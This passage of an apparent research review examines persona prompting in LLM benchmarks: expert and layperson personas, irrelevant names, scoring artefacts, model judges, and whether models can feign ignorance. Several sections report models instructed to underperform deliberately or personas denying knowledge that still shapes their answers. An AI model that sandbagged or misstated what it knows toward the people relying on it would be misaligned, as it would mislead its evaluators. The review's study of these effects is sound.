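The first measure is the expertise advantage. Write M(p, T) for the model's score on task T under persona p, and ∅ for no persona. Then

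Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

An expert persona should never lower a model's test accuracy. It doesn't have to raise it either, since a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert.

The second measure, robustness, takes a set I of irrelevant personas, such as twelve different names, and looks for the worst one:

Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T) over all p in I

This should be zero, because a model called Gustavo should know as much as a model with no name.

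The third is fidelity, which matters most for the persona check. It compares the order in which the personas should score with the order in which they do, using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). Take every possible pair of personas and count the pairs in the expected order (C) and those in the reverse order (D). With n personas and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 if every pair is in the expected order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

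Suppose a layperson persona scores 52%, a student 50% and an expert 60%. These numbers are invented. The expert beats both of the others, as expected, but the student loses to the layperson. Two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Three personas can finish in only six orders:

| Order, lowest score first | Pairs in the expected order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson, student, expert | 3 | 1 |
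| Student, layperson, expert | 2 | 1/3 |
| Layperson, expert, student | 2 | 1/3 |
| Student, expert, layperson | 1 | −1/3 |
| Expert, layperson, student | 1 | −1/3 |
| Expert, student, layperson | 0 | −1 |

With three personas, the expected order would appear by chance one time in six, and τ would be positive half the time, so one run in that order is weak evidence that the personas have any effect. Two independent runs would both produce it by chance one time in 36. Adding personas lowers this probability much faster than repeating the run. With six personas, a single run would produce the expected order by chance one time in 720.

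To guard against chance, *Principled Personas* resampled the models' responses 10,000 times and reported τ only when its 95% interval excluded zero. With three personas, τ can pass this check even if the model treats the student and the layperson the same. If the expert reliably beats the other two, τ can only be 1 or 1/3, depending on which of them scores higher, so the interval excludes zero either way. CPsyExam's scores fit this pattern, with the expert well ahead and the other two close together. A better check for three personas would test each gap separately.

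### How closely scores follow the role

Depending on the model and the kind of expert, an expert persona improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving significantly on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none when its persona was an expert in a fairly specific area. When its persona was an expert in a very narrow area, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

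To test fidelity, *Principled Personas* uses three scales of expertise. The education scale has six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate education. The domain scale goes from an expert in an unrelated field, to one in a related field, to one in the field being tested. The specialisation scale goes from broad to niche, for example from history to ancient history to Minoan civilisation.

In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose along the education ladder, with significantly positive τ in 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller Llama and Gemma models mostly didn't show this pattern, and neither did any Qwen model. For most models, most results on the domain ladder were not significant, so a persona with expertise in the wrong subject usually did about as well as one with expertise in the right subject. On the specialisation ladder, 74% to 88% of results were not significant.

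The average gains are also small. A regression over all the models and tasks gives statistically significant gains of 0.7 percentage points for each step in education, 0.2 for each step in domain match and 0.8 for each step in specialisation. The five steps in education from uneducated to graduate would add about 3.5 points if every step counted equally, although the graduate persona did not follow the trend. The two steps from an unrelated expert to a matching one add only 0.4 points.

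That last figure is relevant to the Vicuna puzzle because it measures the effect of changing only the expert's field. On an exam the size of CPsyExam's multiple-choice test, 0.4 points is about 16 questions. The figure is an average over many tasks, including school maths and logic puzzles, and the effect in psychology could well be larger. Still, if changing the field affects accuracy so little, a gap of several points between an expert and an ordinary person probably comes mostly from something other than the field.

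The effect also depends on the subject. Expert personas raised accuracy or left it unchanged on history questions in every model, but on physics and engineering questions they lowered it or left it unchanged. A history exam would therefore be more likely to pass the persona check than a physics exam, for reasons that seem unrelated to which exam is more valid.

Some of the gains from specialised expert personas may come from hints about the task rather than from expertise. Another model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote these personas after reading each question, and the worked examples it had to imitate can contain such hints. In one set of tasks, the model reads a passage with an altered fact, and the correct answer follows the passage rather than the truth. The most specialised persona in the example for these tasks is an expert in using information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge",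 which is an instruction for solving them. It isn't surprising, then, that expert personas helped, or at least did no harm, on these tasks in every model.

### Names and favourite colours

The researchers also tested irrelevant personas, using twelve names from various cultures ("Your name is Fatima") and six favourite colours. The worst name or colour changed the score significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Large models were affected too, with Llama-3.1-70B at the top of that range for colours. The biggest drops were almost 30 points, several times the average difference between the lowest and highest education levels.

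Robustness is defined by the worst persona in each set, which makes these figures look somewhat worse than they are. If each name moved the score at random, with a standard deviation of one point around the model's usual score, the worst of twelve names would still come out about 1.6 points low on average. But such random variation doesn't explain a drop of almost 30 points. Names and colours also lower scores significantly in the regression, which averages over the personas.

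In 3% to 14% of tasks, however, accuracy was significantly higher with every irrelevant persona in the set than with no persona. In those tasks, simply having a description in the prompt seems to have helped.

Salewski and colleagues had found something similar on MMLU. When they added "black", "white", "male" or "female" to their expert personas, both Vicuna and ChatGPT scored consistently worse than with unlabelled expert personas, even though race and gender have no bearing on how much an expert knows.

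A benchmark builder therefore has to compare a model's drop in accuracy under a layperson persona with the same model's drop under an irrelevant persona. *Principled Personas* tested instructions telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes and to match the persona's level of knowledge. These instructions made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust, but not the smaller ones, and they did not consistently improve fidelity.

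### Evidence that personas carry domain information

The best evidence that personas can still have an effect comes from an experiment in which models had to write descriptions. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Vicuna to describe types of birds and cars as different personas, then removed the names of the types from the descriptions. They gave the descriptions to CLIP, a separate model that matches text with pictures, and measured how often it could use them to identify the right type in a photograph.

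When CLIP classified cars using ChatGPT's descriptions, its accuracy was about 4% if ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% if it wrote as a twenty-year-old. The two-year-old persona described a Hummer mainly as big and going "vroom vroom". Expertise also mattered. The car mechanic persona described cars about twice as well as the ornithologist persona, which had the same advantage with birds. Both personas are experts, and a confident tone would not help CLIP classify images, so the persona changed how much useful domain information the descriptions contained.

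A multiple-choice question leaves a model much less room to omit details to fit a persona. A model playing a two-year-old can leave the manufacturer out of a description without getting anything wrong, but on an exam it has to choose from options that include the correct answer.

Some evidence suggests that domain information also helps on multiple-choice tests. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain prompt with one that made the model an expert in the question's subject. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, the expert role made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B (75.6% without it and 75.4% with it), but raised Qwen3-32B from 83.4% to 85.2%. The larger model improved in 22 subjects and got worse in 4. If the role had no effect and each subject were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split that uneven would happen about one time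 in 2,000. The smaller model's split was 14 to 12, which is consistent with chance.

Zhuang and colleagues explain this by saying that a role helps only when the model correctly understands the persona and its field. To test this, they wrote fuller descriptions of the expert for subjects in which the role had lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy. The loss in anatomy shrank from 9% to 4%, and the loss in college physics disappeared. These results fit their explanation, but they had chosen the subjects because the first prompt did badly on them, and scores picked for being unusually low tend to rise on a second try with any prompt. Applying the fuller descriptions to all the subjects would have been a fairer test.

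They also did not try an expert from the wrong field, so the gain might come from the word "expert" or from naming the subject. The second is a serious possibility because mentioning the field can help even when it describes somebody else. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), the persona described the person asking the question, and the model was given no role. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, accuracy rose for almost all models when the asker's description fitted the topic. When it didn't fit, models lost up to 55% of their usual accuracy.

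In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared twelve personas they had written, including a scientist, a humanities scholar, a critic and a safety monitor. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU. The table shows accuracy in the two fields for which they had an expert persona. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the two R1 models are trained to reason at length before answering.

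| Model | Field | No persona | Average of the 12 personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | STEM | 68.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humanities | 63.6% | 62.1% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-7B | STEM | 50.9% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Humanities | 54.6% | 54.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STEM | 58.9% | 36.5% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humanities | 65.1% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | STEM | 46.9% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
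| R1-Llama-8B | Humanities | 47.7% | 44.7% | 45.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | STEM | 55.7% | 35.8% | 36.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Humanities | 44.1% | 29.6% | 30.9% |

The matching expert beats the average persona in all ten rows, though by 2.5 points or less in eight of them, so the expert's field seems to matter. The rows are not ten independent confirmations, because they involve only two expert personas, which might be better written than the rest.

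Models never score higher with the matching expert persona than with no persona. Llama-3.1-8B loses about 14 points when given an expert persona. A check that compares only expert, student and layperson personas would treat the expert score as the model's full ability, even though all three personas may have lowered the score by different amounts.

Even a "no persona" baseline needs some care, because Llama comes with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that a persona replaces. When Hu and colleagues removed that prompt without replacing it, Llama's overall MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. Some of the accuracy drop that seems to come from adding a persona may therefore come from losing the default prompt. Qwen's default prompt already tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, which is arguably a role.

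Hu and colleagues conclude that expert personas damage the recall of knowledge, but their overall figures include subjects for which they had no expert persona. For the social sciences, which include psychology in MMLU, and for the miscellaneous subjects, they used a prompt describing a highly capable, helpful assistant. With that prompt, Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options, while its score on the miscellaneous subjects fell by only about 6 points. It is hard to believe that the same prompt damaged recall so much more in one group than in the other, so a fault in the testing seems more likely.

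These results conflict with those of Zhuang and colleagues, who found that expert roles helped Qwen3-32B. Model size probably explains some of the difference, since their smallest model gained nothing either. Persona length may explain more, since CPsyExam's role prompts are long. Hu and colleagues found that a persona of about five tokens (word fragments) lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and one of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%.

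All of these models are much weaker than the best ones now in use. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write their personas but did not test it in a role. In *Principled Personas*, larger models followed the domain ladder more closely, but they were no better at following the education ladder and no more robust to names and colours in the persona. If that trend continues, a current model might respond well to "expert in psychology" and still be unreliable when asked to play someone who never studied it.

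### Scoring rules and wording

Some very large persona effects on fixed-answer tests appear to come from the scoring. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested expert roles with 20 models, up to GPT-4.1, on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points. They also found that unconventional roles lowered performance, and concluded that the role has to suit the task.

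Gemma 3 12B made the 44-point gain on five-option algebra problems. It scored 21% with a plain prompt, 23% when asked to think step by step, and 67% with an expert persona. But 21% is about what guessing would give, and the same model solved 86% of grade-school maths problems with the plain prompt. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it scored 85% with the plain prompt and 33% when asked to think step by step, a drop that can't be explained by a lack of scientific knowledge.

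The scoring rule is a likely explanation. Khan and colleagues' program took the first token in the reply that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a model discussed option A before settling on C, the program could record its answer as A. An expert role that made the model state its answer first would then produce a large gain without changing what the model knew.

An expert role can also lower accuracy. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 73% to 40% on elementary science when given one. If a layperson prompt had caused that drop, it would have looked like strong evidence that the persona check works. The grade-school maths problems have numerical answers, which leaves less room for confusion over answer letters, and the roles changed the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B on them by little more than a point.

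Taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer avoids this problem, but scores still depend on the prompt's wording. Zhuang and colleagues translated their expert prompt into several languages, keeping the stated expertise the same. Llama3-8B scored 53.9% on MMLU-Redux without a role, 52.4% with the English prompt and 24.9% with the Khmer one, about what guessing would give.

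Small changes to the test setup also affect accuracy. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on five open models under 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures (how randomly the model picks its words). For the same persona, accuracy differed between two settings by an average of 1.0 point in the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 6.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 6.6-point difference is larger than *Principled Personas* found for a step on any of its ladders. Which persona scored best or worst could also depend on the setting. The way the question was presented mattered more than the temperature.

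A model's accuracy can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Guerra-Solano and Li tested personas in 48 settings. Of the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting, Qwen2.5-14B, the most consistent model on this measure, got 47% right in all 48. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a similar result for student personas on reading comprehension. High- and low-proficiency students differed by only 0.56 points in accuracy, averaged over the models, yet in the typical model, personas disagreed on 23% of the answers. On many questions, the low-proficiency student must have been right where the high-proficiency student was wrong, or the two must have given different wrong answers.

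The difference of 0.56 points, or roughly one question in 180, was statistically significant and in the expected direction. Although small, it would have been enough for the test to pass a persona check that required only those two things.

### Ratings by a model judge

When questions have no fixed answers, researchers often ask another model to rate the written responses, and expert personas affect these ratings differently from accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions in six fields, including psychology, with and without an expert role. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from one to five on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it. In this table, "retrieved expert" means the most suitable of 38 detailed roles for each question, selected by a search and then by another model.

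| Rating (out of 5) | No role | General expert | Retrieved expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The expert personas sounded more expert and were harder to follow, but the judge found them no more accurate. The retrieved expert personas also wrote longer answers, with more caveats and technical terms. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may favor length and professional vocabulary for their own sake, so the gain in depth may partly reflect style.

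In psychology, the retrieved expert role averaged 4.45, compared with 4.39 for no role. Xiao and colleagues think roles help there because many of the questions ask for advice, where caution and structure are useful. Across all six fields, the role helped slightly on questions that asked for advice and hurt on those that asked for an explanation. An exam question about who devised a theory is closer to a request for an explanation.

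Hu and colleagues report that expert personas raised judged scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. In one example, an email asking a supervisor for feedback, the model given a professional writer persona added a subject line and a numbered list, and its rating rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. However, the average effect of using an expert matched to each category varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 7.23 to 7.46, Qwen2.5-7B's hardly changed, and Mistral-7B's fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

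When a benchmark builder runs the persona check on written answers and uses a model as judge, the expert persona's answers may well score higher for their depth even though every persona gets the same facts right. The builder can check for this by scoring accuracy separately, against a fixed list of points that a correct answer must contain.

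## Whether a model can answer as if it did not know

A model that answers the Bloom question as a layperson might ignore what it knows and choose as someone who had never heard of Bloom would. It might use that knowledge but sound ignorant, hesitating before it picks Bloom. Or it might recognise the right answer and deliberately choose a wrong one.

These would affect a multiple-choice score very differently. A model that can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 would normally score about 70.

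| As a layperson, the model | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| leaves out everything it knows and guesses | 100 × ¼ = 25 |
| uses its knowledge but sounds ignorant | 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70 |
| deliberately misses every question it knows | 0 + 40 × ¼ = 10 |

Most real scores will fall between these, and such a total doesn't show how the model reached it. A model could score 40 by ignoring what it knew on 40 questions and guessing (20 + 80 × ¼), or by ignoring nothing and deliberately missing 30 questions (30 + 40 × ¼).

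### Scores below chance

A score well below chance is easier to interpret, and psychologists use such scores to catch people who fake memory loss or blindness. In a forced-choice test, the person has to pick one of two answers to every question, and someone who really can't tell them apart gets about half right. On 100 questions, guessing gives a score of 35 or lower in fewer than 1 in 500 tests, so someone who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

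Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that, in laboratory studies, forced choice tests catch 40% to 60% of fakers and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases. Many fakers escape because they see how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near 50%. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who used this strategy to fake red-green colour blindness. In the standard version of the test, total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. How often they switched between right and wrong answers distinguished them somewhat better, because people who try to look random switch too often. A score near chance is therefore only weak evidence that somebody doesn't know the answers.

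The argument also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options. If one of the wrong options is especially tempting, laypeople can score below chance without deliberately avoiding the correct answer.

ChatGLM2-6B scored well above chance on CPsyExam when prompted to answer as an ordinary person, so it can't have given wrong answers to most of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, though it may have done so on some.

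Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the below-chance test on three small models, using ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, no model fell below 10% in any of four subjects. Two answered mostly as usual. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse by answering E or F 58% of the time, but its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct, two of them dropped as low as 2% or 3% in some subjects, which shows that they could avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform hadn't made them do so.

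A habit like Llama's can also lower a score. Llama's psychology score fell from 57.6% to 41.8%, which would look like a clear success in a persona check, even though the same habit would lower its score in any subject it knew.

Cacioli also had the models answer as a struggling undergraduate. In psychology, all three scored about 2 points higher than without the role, but each answered only about 167 questions in this condition, so the rise is well within sampling error. There was no sign of a drop either, and the questions can hardly explain its absence.

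### Forecasting things that have already happened

Forecasting questions allow a comparison between pretended and real ignorance, because a model can't know the outcome of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. A psychology exam doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the model would have scored if its training data had contained no psychology.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to test nine models on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, and about 275 resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than any of the outcomes. A model that fully followed this instruction would forecast the old questions about as badly as the new ones.

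They measured the forecasts with the Brier score. If a model gives probability *p* to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

B = (p − y)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% in business and only 33% in politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that elections and wars are harder for models to suppress because they get so much coverage. If exam facts behave the same way, the famous ones would be the hardest to leave out. That error would at least resemble real laypeople, who are also more likely to know the famous facts.

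Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once the instruction was in place. The forecasts were still too good, even though over 98% of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the simulated date, so checking the reasoning for leaks would usually have found nothing wrong. Among the exceptions, Gemini-2.5-Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the parliaments that had ratified the decision.

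The three models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 when the models answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. These three may be worse at suppressing knowledge, or they may have remembered more outcomes to begin with and so had more left after suppressing the same share.

Differences in difficulty explain little of the models' gap between the old and new questions, which averaged about 0.07 under the instruction. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, a difference of 0.011.

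The simulated date may also distort the comparison, because a model that had really forgotten everything since January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the old questions but two years or more on the new ones. It would probably do somewhat worse on the new ones even if it followed the instruction perfectly, so the 52% may overstate the leak.

A comparison between two of the models avoids this problem, because both answered the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions that resolved in that quarter, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither could know. This is the best evidence in the study that knowledge of the outcomes affected the models' answers.

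### When the question names the thing to forget

Telling a model to ignore a fact seems to work better when the question asks for that fact directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and counted how often this changed their answers. It worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who is president of the United States, but 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer without being asked about. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

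Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, with about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. Li and colleagues used a different task and found apparently the opposite. A reasoning model can work out that the Olympics happen every four years and arrive at 2020. A forecasting question has no earlier answer to reconstruct, and neither does an exam question for someone who never studied the subject. A model that sets aside Donald Trump as the current president can answer Joe Biden, but it isn't clear what it should answer when it sets aside Bloom.

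The case questions in CPsyExam are probably closer to the Olympics example. A model told to answer as an ordinary person can avoid every technical term and still use its knowledge of diagnosis to pick the option that names the patient's core problem.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that a better prompt helps a model suppress what it knows. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether various historical events had ever occurred, with a simulated cutoff up to nine years before each event. The plain instruction worked 72.0% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when the model first wrote one short sentence stating its cutoff and another recalling a relevant fact with its date. The correct answer was "no" in every test, so some of the gain may come from the model saying "no" more readily.

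Measured success also depends heavily on which questions the researchers keep. GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' study and on 57% in Asai and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same basic instruction, but Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without it.

The two extra sentences made Llama follow the instruction better without changing its weights or reducing its knowledge of history. A benchmark builder could similarly have the model first state that it has never studied psychology. If the score then fell further, the drop would show how the prompt affects the model's answers, but the quality of the exam would not have changed.

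### Personas that deny knowing a product

An opinion has no correct answer, so leaked knowledge is harder to spot. For each real item in a survey, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, therefore invented a fictitious counterpart. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with the made-up "Psyllyer humb". They kept only counterparts that none of their models claimed to recognise. Then they had five commercial models from Google and OpenAI rate both items in each pair on a seven-point scale, in the role of someone who had never heard of either.

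If the model ignored what it knew, it should rate a real item and its twin about the same. But 88 real items with a good record, such as supplements that work, scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). In a separate test of 24 real items, the researchers asked the same kind of persona whether it knew the item. On each of two models, it said no all 96 times. So the personas denied knowing things that still seemed to affect their ratings.

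Items with a bad record showed almost no gap on average because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. On questions about how safe a household chemical is, the real, hazardous product scored 0.57 points below its invented twin. On questions about a brand, such as how likely the person was to buy from the company, a real company with a bad record scored 0.63 points above an invented one. Knowledge of the hazard seems to affect the answers in the first case, and perhaps only a sense that the name is familiar does in the second. Lee and colleagues noticed this split after seeing the average, and the two sets of questions also covered different products, so the finding needs to be replicated.

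An effect of 0.32 is fairly small compared with the ratings from expert personas, which were free to use what they knew and rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Some of the 0.32 may also come from the wording. "Husk" suggests a plant and "humb" suggests nothing, so a real person who had never heard of psyllium might also prefer "husk". The invented names carried some such information too, since with no persona the models rated the twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones. Lee and colleagues had no ratings from real people to compare with.

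Even so, the experiment rules out one cheap way to validate a layperson persona, which is to ask it whether it knows the subject.

### Characters who overhear too much

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested video-game-style characters. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what they said. The model can read the Spanish in its prompt, but the character shouldn't be able to say what it means.

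Each scene had a twin with a different hidden object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that named the hidden fact from their own scene and subtracted the share that named the twin's. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Most of these models used the hidden fact even though they answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive.

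Five of the six proprietary models leaked little, at most 9 points in the main tests, and still repeated what the character was allowed to know. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked up to 36 points. In scenes where the prompt only listed the character's languages, more reasoning effort reduced its leak from 26 points to 3.

Some models' scores depended heavily on how the prompt was written. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's details, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 9 to 68 when only the description of the character changed. Combining several such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13, but barely changed the scores of the other four proprietary models.

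These experiments tested facts in the prompt, not facts from training, so the numbers don't apply to an exam. A model that can avoid mentioning the mirror may still be bad at answering as if it had never read about Bloom. Zhang stopped the leaks by removing from the prompt whatever the character couldn't perceive, but editing a prompt can't remove knowledge of Bloom from the weights. The sensitivity to layout probably does apply to exams, since small changes in presentation also changed accuracy in the persona experiments on ordinary exams.

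### Models that do get worse on request

There is also good evidence that models can lower their performance to suit a role. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent in the conversation then asks the model, as the child, where Maxi will look. Most children get this right by about four and a half. Younger children tend to say the drawer, because they don't yet separate what Maxi knows from what they know.

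Overall, the simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their stated age rose, which is the pattern a successful persona check would show. However, GPT-4 often performed too well for the age it was simulating. On the chocolate task, it gave a high proportion of correct answers even when simulating a one-year-old.

One of the failures shows why playing ignorant is difficult. A model playing a two-year-old answered "cupboard", which is correct, and added a note that a child of that age would get it wrong. The model correctly described how children that age think but couldn't work out which answer a two-year-old would give.

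Children's answers to the Maxi task are also unusually easy to imitate, because psychologists have published a great deal about how children fail it. A model can copy the known result without setting aside what it knows, but it has no comparable record of how ordinary people answer thousands of Chinese psychology questions.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a less scripted task. They had seven models solve school maths problems as a middle-school student who is bad at maths. In a further step, the model checked whether its answer suited such a student and then revised it.

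| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

These are averages over three runs on the same 100 problems. The drops for Claude and the Llama models are far too large to be due to chance, so some models clearly can answer as if they did not know. But o1's score did not drop. A model judge still rated its weak and strong students as quite different, 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, because the weak one hesitated and made slips. The weak student then corrected the slips and reached the right answer, so it only sounded ignorant.

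The prompt also explicitly listed the student's difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes. When the researchers instead used a single sentence saying that the student was below average, the strong and weak students gave identical answers. So the large drops may reflect deliberate mistakes more than missing knowledge. The below-chance test can't distinguish the two here, because the answers are numbers and a guesser would get almost none right.

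When prompted to answer maths questions as a weak student, Claude scored 74%. Adding the student's race to the prompt raised the score to between 88% and 90%, depending on the race. A student's race is no reason to expect a higher score. The most likely explanation is that the longer description weakened the effect of the instruction to do badly.

### What partial suppression does to the check

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *K* of the questions on a four-option exam and guesses on the rest. As a layperson, it leaves out a share *s* of that knowledge and guesses on those questions too. Ignoring deliberate mistakes, its scores are

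expert: ¼ + ¾K

layperson: ¼ + ¾K(1 − s)

and the drop is the difference, ¾Ks. Now take *K* = 0.8, and compare models that differ only in how much they leave out.

| Share of knowledge left out | Expert score | Layperson score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| 50% | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 87.5% | 85% | 32.5% | 52.5 points |

A real layperson who knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 32.5% (bottom row). A model that leaves out only 20% of its knowledge would make the gap between expert and layperson look less than a quarter of its true size. A small drop, like the 5.4 points in CPsyExam, is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse real laypeople would do. Deliberate mistakes make the drop larger, so it isn't a reliable lower limit either.

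The exam and the model's knowledge are the same in every row, and only how well the model follows the prompt changes. *K* can be worked out from the expert score alone, so the layperson run adds only *s*, which depends on how well the model follows the prompt. In the maths experiment, which used the same problems each time, a tester would have seen the weak student lose 2 points with GPT-3.5-turbo and 25 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 72 after revision.

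A defender of the check could fairly object that *s* need not be the same for every question. A model that imitated a layperson well would miss the Bloom question but still correctly answer the one about the man washing fruit. Its errors would then give some indication of which questions need training in psychology, but we can't identify that pattern from the totals that Zhao and colleagues published.

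## Whether simulated students make real students' mistakes

If a student persona answers as a student would, it should get a realistic total score, miss the questions that real students miss, and choose the same wrong options they choose.

Suppose a real class averages 60% on ten questions, and two personas each get six of the ten right. These results are invented.

| Question | Real class, share correct | Persona A | Persona B |
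|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Right | Right |
| 2 | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 85% | Right | Right |
| 4 | 80% | Right | Right |
| 5 | 70% | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | 55% | Right | Wrong |
| 7 | 45% | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | 35% | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | 25% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | 20% | Wrong | Right |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Persona B misses a question that nine in ten students got right but answers the hardest one correctly. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely each persona's results follow the class's. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, persona A's answers correlate with the class's at 0.89 and persona B's at exactly 0. Judged only by their totals, the two personas would look equally realistic.

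A student's wrong answer can show how they reasoned. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers to maths problems, gives the example of ½ + ⅓, with 5/6, 2/5 and 1/5 among the options. Many students choose 2/5 because they add the numerators and denominators separately. A simulated student that chooses 1/5 is also wrong, but not for a reason that many students share.

### Personas that hardly ever fail

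In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, with 1,198 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, using 750 reading questions on 156 texts. The prompt told the model that it was simulating a fifth-grader in Norway taking a reading test, and that the student might not always answer correctly. The models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%, while the pupils averaged 68.7%.

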